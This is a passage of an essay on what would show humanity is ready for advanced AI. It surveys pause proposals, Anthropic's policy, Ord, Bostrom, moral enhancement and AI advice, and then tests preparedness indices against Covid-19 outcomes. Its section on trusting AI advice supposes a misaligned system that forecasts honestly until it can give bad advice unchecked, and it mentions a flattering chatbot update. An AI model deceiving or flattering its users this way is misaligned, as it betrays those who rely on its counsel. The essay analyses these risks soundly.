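The policy now takes account of the world around the model, but in the opposite way from a readiness criterion. Advocates of waiting want the most restraint when the surrounding institutions are least mature, whereas Anthropic promises delay when it is comfortably ahead or when its rivals are careful, and makes no such promise in a close race against careless ones. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible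 ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This collective action argument may well be correct, but it implies that one company cannot by itself make the fourth claim behind waiting true, namely that people would act on what they recognise.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they came to prefer openness about the constraints to a promise the company would not have kept, and they welcome the new policy's requirement for regular public risk reports. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later abandon, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

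Even a criterion about models, which can be tested repeatedly in a way that a civilisation cannot, proved hard to apply. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pay for costly safeguards.

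### Wisdom or only safety?

None of these proposals explicitly makes wisdom a condition. In the press release for the 2025 statement, wisdom comes up only in Prince Harry's remark that the test of progress is "how wisely we steer".

The 2023 letter comes closest in substance to requiring wisdom. To be confident that AI's effects will be positive, people have to decide what counts as positive, and the letter asks outright whether we should automate fulfilling jobs or develop minds that might replace us, which are questions about ends. The 2025 statement leaves the choice of ends to the public, without requiring that the public be wise. In the treaty draft, the clearest reference to anything like wisdom is the phrase "due caution", which describes how people behave rather than what they have built. Brundage's definition amounts to institutional maturity, though the word "beneficially" goes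 slightly further. Anthropic's thresholds concern only safety, although the company also promises to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

There is a reasonable case for leaving wisdom out of the conditions. Outsiders can examine a safety argument or count the researchers who accept it, but nobody can examine wisdom in this way, so it is easy to claim or deny. Applying the conditions still takes good judgement about risks, because somebody has to decide whether a risk is manageable, a project is duly cautious or an argument is strong. A person who lacked that judgement could declare every condition met.

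The table sorts each proposal's conditions into four types. Technical conditions concern the systems and their safeguards, institutional ones concern the organisations around them, epistemic ones concern what people know and how sure they are, and democratic ones concern the public's say in the decision.

| Proposal | Technical | Institutional | Epistemic | Democratic | Wisdom or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
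| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, 2023 | Systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt | Outside experts audit shared protocols | Well-justified confidence in positive effects and manageable risks | No delegation to unelected technology leaders | Safety, and some judgement about ends |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Safe and controllable development | None stated, though "will be done" implies some | Broad scientific consensus | Strong public buy-in | Safety and consent |
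| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty, 2025 | Years of solved alignment problems | Controls on misuse and proliferation; a monitored global project | Established consensus that alignment methods work | None listed | Safety, with a trace of wisdom in "due caution" |
| Brundage, definition of readiness, 2024 | Safe and secure development and deployment | Ability to govern increasingly capable systems | None stated | None stated | Institutional maturity |
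| Anthropic, policy version 3.0, 2026 | Safeguards that match a model's capabilities | Delay depends on the company's lead or its rivals' precautions | A strong argument about catastrophic risk | None stated | Safety |

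## How could humanity become ready, and what would show it?

Proposals for a pause or a prohibition mostly describe the conditions under which development could resume, with much less on how a society would reach them. People who have thought about this disagree on what humanity most lacks. Some would build stronger institutions, while others would start by improving the minds of the people who run them, or the methods we use to settle questions of value. Still others expect to get much of the missing wisdom from AI itself, in which case humanity would not have to be fully wise before building it.

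### Security first, then reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* sets out the best-known plan that starts with institutions. Humanity would first achieve existential security, then undertake the long reflection, and only then take bold steps that it could not undo, such as redesigning human biology.

Existential security does not require zero risk. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, sets out his arithmetic. If humanity brought the risk down to 1% a century and held it there, it could expect to last about another 100 centuries, which is only 5% of the time it has already survived. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, its chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

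(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.5%,

because the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10%. The commentary points out that a constant risk would also do if it were tiny enough. One in 100 trillion a year, kept up for a trillion years, comes to about 1%.

Ord thinks that continually lowering the risk is less demanding than it sounds, because institutions a society builds to watch for one danger will also help with the next. A constant effort can therefore produce a declining risk. He wants institutions that keep up to date on coming dangers and can act decisively, with many countries acting together where necessary.

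Success would mean a low and falling risk, but nobody can observe that directly. If the risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, there is still a five in six chance that the century will pass without catastrophe. Survival is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low on any timescale that a government cares about, and people would have to judge by how institutions treat new dangers. Ord's description suggests looking for a society that manages each new risk from its onset or avoids it altogether.

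The long reflection, as the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill describes it, would guide what humanity does with advanced AI once it exists, so it gives no direct reason to postpone building it. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, in a society with vastly more intelligence at its disposal than ours. In one interview he supposed that somebody had already solved the problem of controlling AI, and said it would be reckless to then tell the AI to work out what is right and do it. Someone who wants to postpone advanced AI can appeal to existential security instead, since Ord regards AI as the greatest single danger that humanity has to bring under control.

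The economist Robin Hanson opposes the long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, correlated across people and over time, add up within a few decades to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, nobody chose to build modern cities around the car, but rebuilding them now would be very expensive. Hanson says that preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, enough to deserve the name "world government".

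He also expects that after generations in a static society devoted to discussing values, many people would come to see that society as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and the reflection might go on forever. Wide agreement would also no longer be good evidence of success, since people might agree because they had thought carefully or only because they had never known anything else.

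Ord's idea is much more modest than the version Hanson attacks. He hopes for the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from jeopardising everyone's future, and he shares the fear that a single world government could lock in bad values. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post that defends a version of the idea, says that Ord never meant his idea as an exact proposal, and concedes that freezing progress for 1,000 years is untenable. A reflection confined to a few decisions, such as whether to settle other star systems, would leave cities and customs free to change.

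I think that answers the charge of stagnation fairly well, but not the point about correlated choices.

The developments that shape the future may never arise as single decisions that anyone could postpone. Letting the restrictions lapse unless people renewed them could deal with the veto, but an impatient minority might then be able to end the reflection early by blocking renewal.

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, sees a problem with eliminating existential risk before reflecting. Eliminating it might require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government, and setting one up is the kind of momentous decision that people were supposed to reflect on first. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that treating security and reflection as distinct stages may therefore make no sense.

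MacAskill now prefers a broader idea he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer itself towards something truly good. Forethought, the research group where he works, presents the long reflection as only one proposal for what viatopia would look like. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview summary, he compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process of deliberation and left the outcome open. That is more flexible than 10,000 years of debate, but he still considers the distribution of power and the timing of major decisions open questions, so it is hard to say yet what reaching viatopia would look like.

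### Policing and global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more specific about what institutions would need to be able to do. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it, and nobody can put a ball back.

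Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between states. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

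Bostrom says general protection would require two capacities. Preventive policing would let a state intercept almost any individual or small group preparing an act of mass destruction. Strong global governance would make states cooperate on vital security interests even when each has good reason to defect. Both are needed because a government that watches all its citizens can still start a war, and a treaty between governments will not by itself stop a lone poisoner. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. With both capacities in place, he argues, it would be safe to go on inventing even if some possible technologies would by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

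If governments dismantled their nuclear arsenals under inspection, that would be a fairly clear sign of readiness, at least in global governance, because it would show that they could solve a hard coordination problem over their own security. They have not come close to doing so. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that they might annihilate each other. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have substantially reduced the danger and, by Bostrom's account, could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

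Policing on this scale could be terrifying. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and AI systems interpret its video and sound in real time. When the software detects something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everybody would cost about $140 per person per year, a total of less than 1% of world output. Despots could use such powers to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use them to impose its views. A world government would add a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology took hold there, the government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way.

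Bostrom raises these dangers himself and offers several replies. Designers could require several independent parties to approve the system before it operated, and could limit what each official sees. A society could also build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off, so that it could respond if a sudden discovery left only hours or days to react. A system that well-meaning people plan in calm times may be less dangerous than one that a frightened government builds hastily in a crisis. He says that even some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, but he declines to judge whether going ahead would be better overall.

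The safeguards would work only if powerful people respected them for decades, so this remedy requires much of the maturity it is supposed to supply. It could also secure survival without making humanity wiser. Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be satisfactory in theory. Someone who wants only to avoid devastation could accept that world, but it would not be enough for someone waiting for humanity to become wise.

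### Making better people

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that institutions can do enough while the people who vote and who run those institutions stay as they are. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the two philosophers argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. We care most about people close to us and about the near future. We feel more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent, and our sympathy hardly grows with the number of victims. These dispositions worked tolerably when one person could hurt only a few others, but they work badly now that a small group could release a pathogen and millions of drivers together warm the planet. This is hard to correct in a democracy, because politicians who ask voters to make sacrifices for foreigners or future generations tend to lose.

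Their remedy is moral enhancement, which means strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice. They would use moral education and, if research finds safe and effective means, drugs or genetic changes. Success would show in people's conduct, for example if voters accepted real sacrifices for people they will never meet.

The science has not gone especially well. Early experiments linked the hormone oxytocin to trust, which made it one of the promising candidates. But Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that it made people favour their own group, which is close to the partiality that Persson and Savulescu want to overcome. Persson and Savulescu concede that effective treatments may not arrive in time.

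The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong, and that doing right is no virtue without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are kind by temperament are no less free than the rest of us, so making others more like them need not reduce anybody's freedom. Their reply seems right for mild treatments that strengthen a motive, but less so for any treatment strong enough to make wrongdoing impossible.

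Bostrom questions how much altruism would be enough. Suppose people will give up a private gain of up to 1% to avoid contributing to a disaster, and enhancement doubles this to 2%. Enhancement then prevents disaster only where the gain from using the destructive technology is between 1% and 2%, because people would already have given up smaller gains and will still pursue larger ones. Raising average altruism would also do little about the one person in a million who wants to destroy everything, since that person is unlikely to seek treatment. Bostrom therefore regards changing people's preferences as a useful supplement to other measures. Persson and Savulescu could fairly reply that more altruistic voters would also be more willing to support those other measures.

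Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would raise human intelligence first. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) observes that their proposed treaty has no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses could help the world through the transition. The case rests on their view that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and that today's researchers are not capable enough to succeed. More capable researchers might find a method that works, or at least recognise that they had not found one. But if the engineering has to start with embryos, the first of these researchers would take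 about twenty years to grow up.

Persson and Savulescu warned against something like this in a 2008 paper. They argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of dangerous knowledge, and would therefore be perilous unless moral enhancement kept pace. A small team working under a treaty is less worrying than a rise in everyone's ability to build weapons, but what the supergeniuses want still matters.

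Somebody would have to certify that the enhanced people were wiser, which is harder than certifying that they were more intelligent. Examiners can test intelligence with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and an ordinary mathematician can often follow a proof that she could never have found. But examiners have no list of correct answers to questions about what humanity should do. If the enhanced team recommended that we never settle other planets, or that we start at once, the rest of us would know only that they disagreed with us. The reason could be greater wisdom or an unnoticed side effect of the treatment. The examiners would also have faults of their own, and those who are partial to their own country may well give the highest marks to candidates who share that partiality.

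The most promising check is probably a record of decisions on smaller cases over many years, including cases whose outcomes everyone can see. People already rely on such records before trusting judges and senior officials with larger cases. A long halt would allow time to build a record, but none of the cases in it would involve superintelligence.

### A method for philosophy

Enhanced people would still have to work out what is valuable, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, doubts that humanity knows how to do this reliably. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He considers several ways AI might still turn out well, but none strikes him as likely. Humanity could solve the important problems beforehand and build the answers into AI.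 It could instead come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as it understands mathematical reasoning, and build that in. AI could learn philosophy from humans, or everyone could stop technological progress some time after AI arrives and hold a long reflection.

*For A Deep Reflection* gives an example of what might depend on the answers. According to totalism, a theory in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories instead add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose there are a billion digital minds, each with a welfare of 1, and the threshold is 10. The population's value is plus one billion under totalism but minus nine billion under the critical-level theory. Philosophers cannot yet say whether a civilisation that filled the galaxy with such minds would have created something wonderful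 or horrific.

Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a competent philosopher can nearly always find a premise to reject in a philosophical argument. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, professional philosophers divided fairly evenly among the three main families of ethical theory. Newer questions are even less settled. MacAskill, himself a moral philosopher, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

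In interviews in 2018, MacAskill suggested that convergence could be a sign of progress. If there is a correct moral view, he would hope that extremely well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on it, and if they did not, he would become more doubtful that there is one. But people also converge through conformity, and one of Hanson's readers worried that the ideas that spread best would come to dominate a long reflection whether or not they were true. Convergence would be stronger evidence if groups with very different starting points had reached it separately. A proposed method of moral reasoning could also be tested on past moral errors. MacAskill mentions that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. A reliable method should have led Aristotle away from that conclusion using what he already knew. This test works only on questions whose answers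 we are confident of, and the questions that matter here are still open.

A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objects to reasoning at length before acting. Any step in an argument may be wrong, so the longer people reason without checking their conclusions against the world, the more likely they are to have made a disastrous mistake. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a 100-step argument has only about a 37% chance of being free of error. The post partly answers this by noting that the alternative is to act on whatever we believe now. If people had gone to the stars a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Someone can expect careful thought to improve such a decision without believing that morality is objective.

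That is a good reason to think before doing something permanent, but a weaker reason to require a finished method before building advanced AI, because humanity might keep its options open without one. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, sees a weakness in relying on those options. Leaving the hard questions to our descendants works if wise and careful people end up in charge, but in that case most bad futures will already have been averted. The greater danger is that events pass a point of no return before careful people have any say. AI could increase that danger if it speeds up engineering more than philosophy.

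### What can be left to aligned AI?

If AI could improve human judgement as fast as it improved engineering, humanity could acquire some of the necessary wisdom while developing AI. *For A Deep Reflection* claims that AI-assisted thought might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, examine how far a society could rely on such help.

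They expect AI that can replace human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human thought and institutional timetables would not speed up to match. They ask readers to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also quote Robert F. Kennedy, who believed that the American government would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours.

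Some people who expect superintelligence draw a simple conclusion. If it is misaligned, everything is lost, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems, so alignment is the only thing to prepare for. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They think nanotechnology and technologies for shaping human preferences will probably come late enough that preparing for them now has limited value, beyond having a few people develop expertise. Their exceptions fall into three groups:

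- **Problems that arrive early.** A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Any superintelligence built later would then belong to that group, and nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. AI could also disrupt public reasoning before anyone could use AI to govern the disruption.
- **Opportunities that close early.** Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years. New institutions take years to negotiate, and leaders serve terms of several years, so the people in office at the start may make most of the decisions.
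- **The help itself.** Early work could make AI useful for a particular problem some months sooner, discourage it from flattering its users, and keep access from being confined to a few company leaders.

Agreements to share power are the most interesting of the opportunities that close early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Both could therefore gain from a binding agreement made before either knows who will win, since the winner would no longer have a reason to make one.

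MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the demand that humanity be fully wise in advance, but they still want a fair amount of wisdom early. They want responsible people in power, and civil servants who can use the best available models. They also suggest agreeing in advance which event would mark the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed marker, gradual change might never persuade everyone that something serious was happening.

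One way they suggest to slow the fastest period of change is to start it earlier. Progress would then be spread over a longer time, and people would have good AI advice before they faced the hardest decisions. They add that societies tend to spend more on safety as they grow wealthier, so a society that got rich from AI before the worst dangers came might be more cautious. This is close to the opposite of a moratorium. It would help only if an earlier start lowered the peak rate of change, and if the loss of time for alignment research did not outweigh the benefit of the advice.

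### Knowing which advice to trust

AI already helps with some of the tasks in collective judgement. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in various conspiracy theories by roughly a fifth, and the effect lasted about two months. Follow-up work suggested that the effect came mostly from relevant facts. Human experts still forecast better than the best language models when MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs an ongoing comparison, projected in October 2025 that the models would catch up in about a year.

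The clearest evidence that AI can help people deliberate comes from a system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. It reads a group's opinions and drafts a statement meant to win wide agreement. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for something similar in diplomacy. Rival governments often fail to reach a good agreement because one of them would have to reveal a secret. AI delegates could exchange the secrets, report only the agreed terms and then delete everything else.

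An AI system that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also talk them into one. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early research in which leading models were only marginally more persuasive than human writers. But they warn that once AI can write fluent arguments for false claims and aim them at narrow audiences, anyone could have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. So a citizen who finds an AI's argument compelling has learned rather little about whether it is true.

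This makes the plan look circular. A society wants AI advice because its judgement is poor, but it needs good judgement to tell good advice from bad. Dai has warned that even well-meaning AI systems might accidentally corrupt human values by exposing people to situations and arguments that their moral intuitions cannot handle. A society corrupted in this way might believe it was growing wiser.

The problem is only partly circular, because people can sometimes judge expertise they lack. Patients choose between doctors without being able to practise medicine, partly because they can see who recovers. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI systems to earn trust in a similar way, by building a record on forecasts and mathematical problems whose answers people can check. They suggest that this trust might then extend to more controversial questions. Different systems could also criticise one another's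 arguments and point out attempts at manipulation, leaving people with the easier task of judging a dispute.

An AI system's good record on checkable questions shows competence, but trusting it on uncheckable ones also requires an assumption about what it is trying to do. A misaligned system could forecast elections accurately for years and give bad advice only when it mattered and nobody could check. Comparing systems from different companies would not expose this if they shared the same fault. So relying on AI's help requires having at least partly solved alignment, and that help cannot by itself show when this has happened. In 2018 MacAskill proposed that AI systems supply the moral arguments while humans judge them, perhaps handing over that judgement very gradually. That is prudent, but a sufficiently persuasive AI adviser could in effect make the decisions without being given the authority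 to do so.

People may also choose the wrong advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models. In April 2025, however, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that training on users' approval had probably contributed. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that political leaders could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology, and might follow only the AI advice that appeals to them.

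A government that changed important policies because of advice it disliked would be a better sign of readiness than any score on a forecasting test. It would have to do so often enough for others to check how the advice turned out. Officials could start doing this now with human advisers.

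## Can the maturity of institutions be measured?

A government that acts on advice it dislikes shows some maturity, but one such case is weak evidence of how it compares with other governments, or with itself ten years earlier. For such comparisons, researchers usually build a composite index, which combines many measurements into a single score. These indices exist for corruption, human development and much else. Researchers might reasonably hope to use one to judge whether the institutions that would have to handle advanced AI are mature enough.

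### How a composite index works

The makers of an index first choose indicators, which are observable things that they expect to go along with the quality they care about. For pandemic preparedness, one indicator might be a working network of laboratories. They then convert every indicator to a common scale, often 0 to 100, because nobody can directly add hospital beds to yes-or-no answers about legislation. Finally they give each indicator a weight and combine the results, usually as a weighted average:

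S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each s is a country's score on one indicator and the weights w add up to 1.

The weights given to different indicators can decide the outcome. Suppose a treaty body scores two countries on three indicators of fitness to regulate advanced AI.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government | 90 | 50 |
| Power to enforce rules on companies | 50 | 70 |
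| Record of keeping international agreements | 40 | 70 |
| **Total with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%** | 67.5 | 60 |
| **Total with weights of 25%, 25% and 50%** | 55 | 65 |

If the body called a country ready at 62 points, only A would be ready under the first set of weights and only B under the second. With enforcement fixed at 25%, A scores higher whenever expertise gets more than about 39% of the weight, and facts about the two countries can't settle whether expertise should get that much. But weights can reverse the order only when each country is stronger on at least one indicator, so if A beat B on all three, it would score higher under any weights.

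An index is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. For an index of preparedness, the test that matters is whether countries with high scores do better when the event happens. Experts' approval of the indicators and agreement with a similar index are weaker evidence, since both indices could share the same mistake. Researchers usually can't compare scores with outcomes, but for pandemics they got the chance within months.

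### The Global Health Security Index

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published the *Global Health Security Index* in October 2019, about two months before China reported the first cases of Covid-19. It produced the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Their researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's launch statement, *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared*, they deliberately used only public information. They preferred yes-or-no questions, which leave less room for opinion, and spent about a year checking the answers.

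The questions fed into 34 indicators in six categories: prevention, early detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which covers political and social conditions that leave a country vulnerable. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries advised on the design. According to the GHS Index's *International Panel of Experts*, the panel decided what to include at a meeting in London in 2017 and did a weighting exercise at another in 2019.

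The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second with 77.9. The world average was 40.2. Countries with 66.7 points or more counted as "most prepared", and those with 33.3 or fewer as "least prepared". These thresholds divide the scale into thirds, and no known evidence about epidemics supports choosing 66.7 in particular.

Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared scores on the index with how 36 mostly rich countries were doing in the pandemic on 15 May 2020. They ranked the countries by cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, each relative to population or to cases, and summed the ranks. The rank correlation between preparedness and performance was −0.41, so countries rated as better prepared tended to do worse. New Zealand, 35th on the index, performed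 best. The United States ranked 32nd of the 36 for performance, the United Kingdom ranked 35th, and the Netherlands, third on the index, ranked last.

Their measure of performance was also a composite index, and a shaky one. It gave New Zealand an impossible recovery rate of 124% and put four countries, including the United Kingdom, below 1%, probably because they did not report recoveries. But the United Kingdom also did badly on deaths alone, ranking 33rd.

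In the figures that Abbey and colleagues reproduce, the United States scored higher than New Zealand in all six categories, so no change to the experts' category weights could have put New Zealand ahead. The problem was the indicators, or the limits of using any inventory of plans and laboratories to predict what a government will do.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a correlation of 0.31 between the index and deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, so countries with higher scores again tended to have more deaths. The correlation disappeared after they adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, each percentage point of which went with a death rate about 10% higher. Among the 26 countries that had detected an imported case by 20 February, the number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China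 explained most of the difference in how quickly countries found their first case, and the index explained very little.

Haider and colleagues ran the same tests on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that countries undergo with the World Health Organization (WHO). Its scores correlated closely with the index's (0.82), but they predicted deaths no better.

The index had looked much better on ordinary diseases. The New Zealand research group PHCC reports that, before Covid-19, the share of deaths due to communicable disease fell by 4.8% for every ten-point rise in a country's score. Someone who validated the index on that evidence alone would have had reasonable grounds to trust it.

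### Trust and corruption

The largest of the early studies was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022). They used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They calculated what each country's infection rate would have been with the world's average income, population density, altitude and seasonal risk. They similarly adjusted the proportion of infected people who died for age, obesity, smoking and other influences on health. Then they tested 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care capacity and a range of social and political conditions against these adjusted figures.

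Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation had any meaningful association with either outcome. But countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government and one another, and where corruption was lower. Trust between people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infections, and trust in government for 7.4%. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented 40.3% of the world's infections (uncertainty interval 24.3% to 51.4%), and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented 12.9% (5.7% to 17.8%).

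I would not read the 40% as a forecast of what a government could achieve by building trust. Low trust is closely associated with income inequality and corruption, so it may partly stand in for them. The trust figures also come from surveys that some countries lack, and the background factors in the first stage left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. Still, there is a plausible mechanism, since even excellent guidance from a health ministry helps only if people follow it, and more trusting middle- and high-income countries also vaccinated more of their people.

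### The reanalysis of 2023

Covid-19 death counts make well-prepared countries look worse than they were. Rich countries have good surveillance, so they count a larger share of their deaths. They also have older populations, and Covid-19 killed older people at much higher rates. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues tried to correct for both differences in 183 countries.

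They replaced reported Covid-19 deaths with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if Covid-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*).

A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as expected from its age structure. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, which is close to zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. With national income held constant, a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower (95% interval −0.37 to −0.06). This is a fairly large effect, given that the population-weighted world average ratio was 1.79.

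*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, published in 2024, separates the correction for missing data from the correction for age. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a score ten points higher on the index was associated with a 3% higher reported death rate. After correcting for missing data, the same difference in score was associated with a 7% lower death rate, and after also correcting for age, with a 10% lower one. Only the last of these results was close to statistical significance.

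The 2023 result is weaker than it first appears. Ledesma and colleagues took their excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they used estimates from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the association disappeared. In countries with low scores, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of those countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups fill the gap with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the other two rely too heavily on reported deaths, but the result still depends on which model one believes for the countries with the least data.

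The p-value for the overall score, 0.0015, was also above the cut-off of 0.0009 that the researchers had set because they were testing 57 measures. One could argue that the overall score was the main hypothesis and needed no such correction. The main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, which came out well into the pandemic, after its makers had revised and expanded the questions. The 2019 edition gave nearly identical results. Three of the eight researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but that does not make them wrong, and they reported the unfavourable comparison themselves.

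Risk environment was the only category whose association persisted after the change of data. Its correlation with the adjusted death ratio was −0.59, and the correlation for government effectiveness, one of its components, was −0.60. This fits fairly well with what Bollyky and colleagues found about trust and corruption, although the two studies' findings on the index as a whole differ. The United States, still first overall, ranked only 30th on risk environment among 57 high-income countries, and 41st on the death ratio.

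The timing of the test also matters. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 between scores and death rates in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. A researcher could therefore have judged the same index misleading, useless or valid, depending on the month.

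Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided the dispute over modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly records. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores on the index had lower excess mortality. But when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the association mostly faded. Advanced economies averaged 57.9 points and emerging ones 47.4, so the index had largely reflected the difference between the two groups.

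The index probably reflects the general capacity of states to some extent, but it is much less useful for judging which of two rich countries will cope better. For advanced AI we would need to compare rich countries in this way, because a few technically strong countries are likely to build it.

Ledesma and colleagues defend the index by saying that its makers intended it as an inventory of resources and plans, not a prediction. An inventory is useful to a minister who wants to know what is missing, but a readiness criterion has to do more because people would rely on it to decide whether to take a risk.

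The index could be used more modestly, to show that a country is unready without ever proving that one is ready. It would have done badly at this too if the pass mark had been its top category, "most prepared". Iceland scored 46.3 and New Zealand 54, both well short of that mark, yet Iceland was among the countries that Bollyky and colleagues judged largely successful at preventing both infection and death.

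### The AI Safety Index

The closest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses companies. Seven reviewers graded nine of them on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a voluntary company survey. The institute converts the letter grades to the American numerical scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

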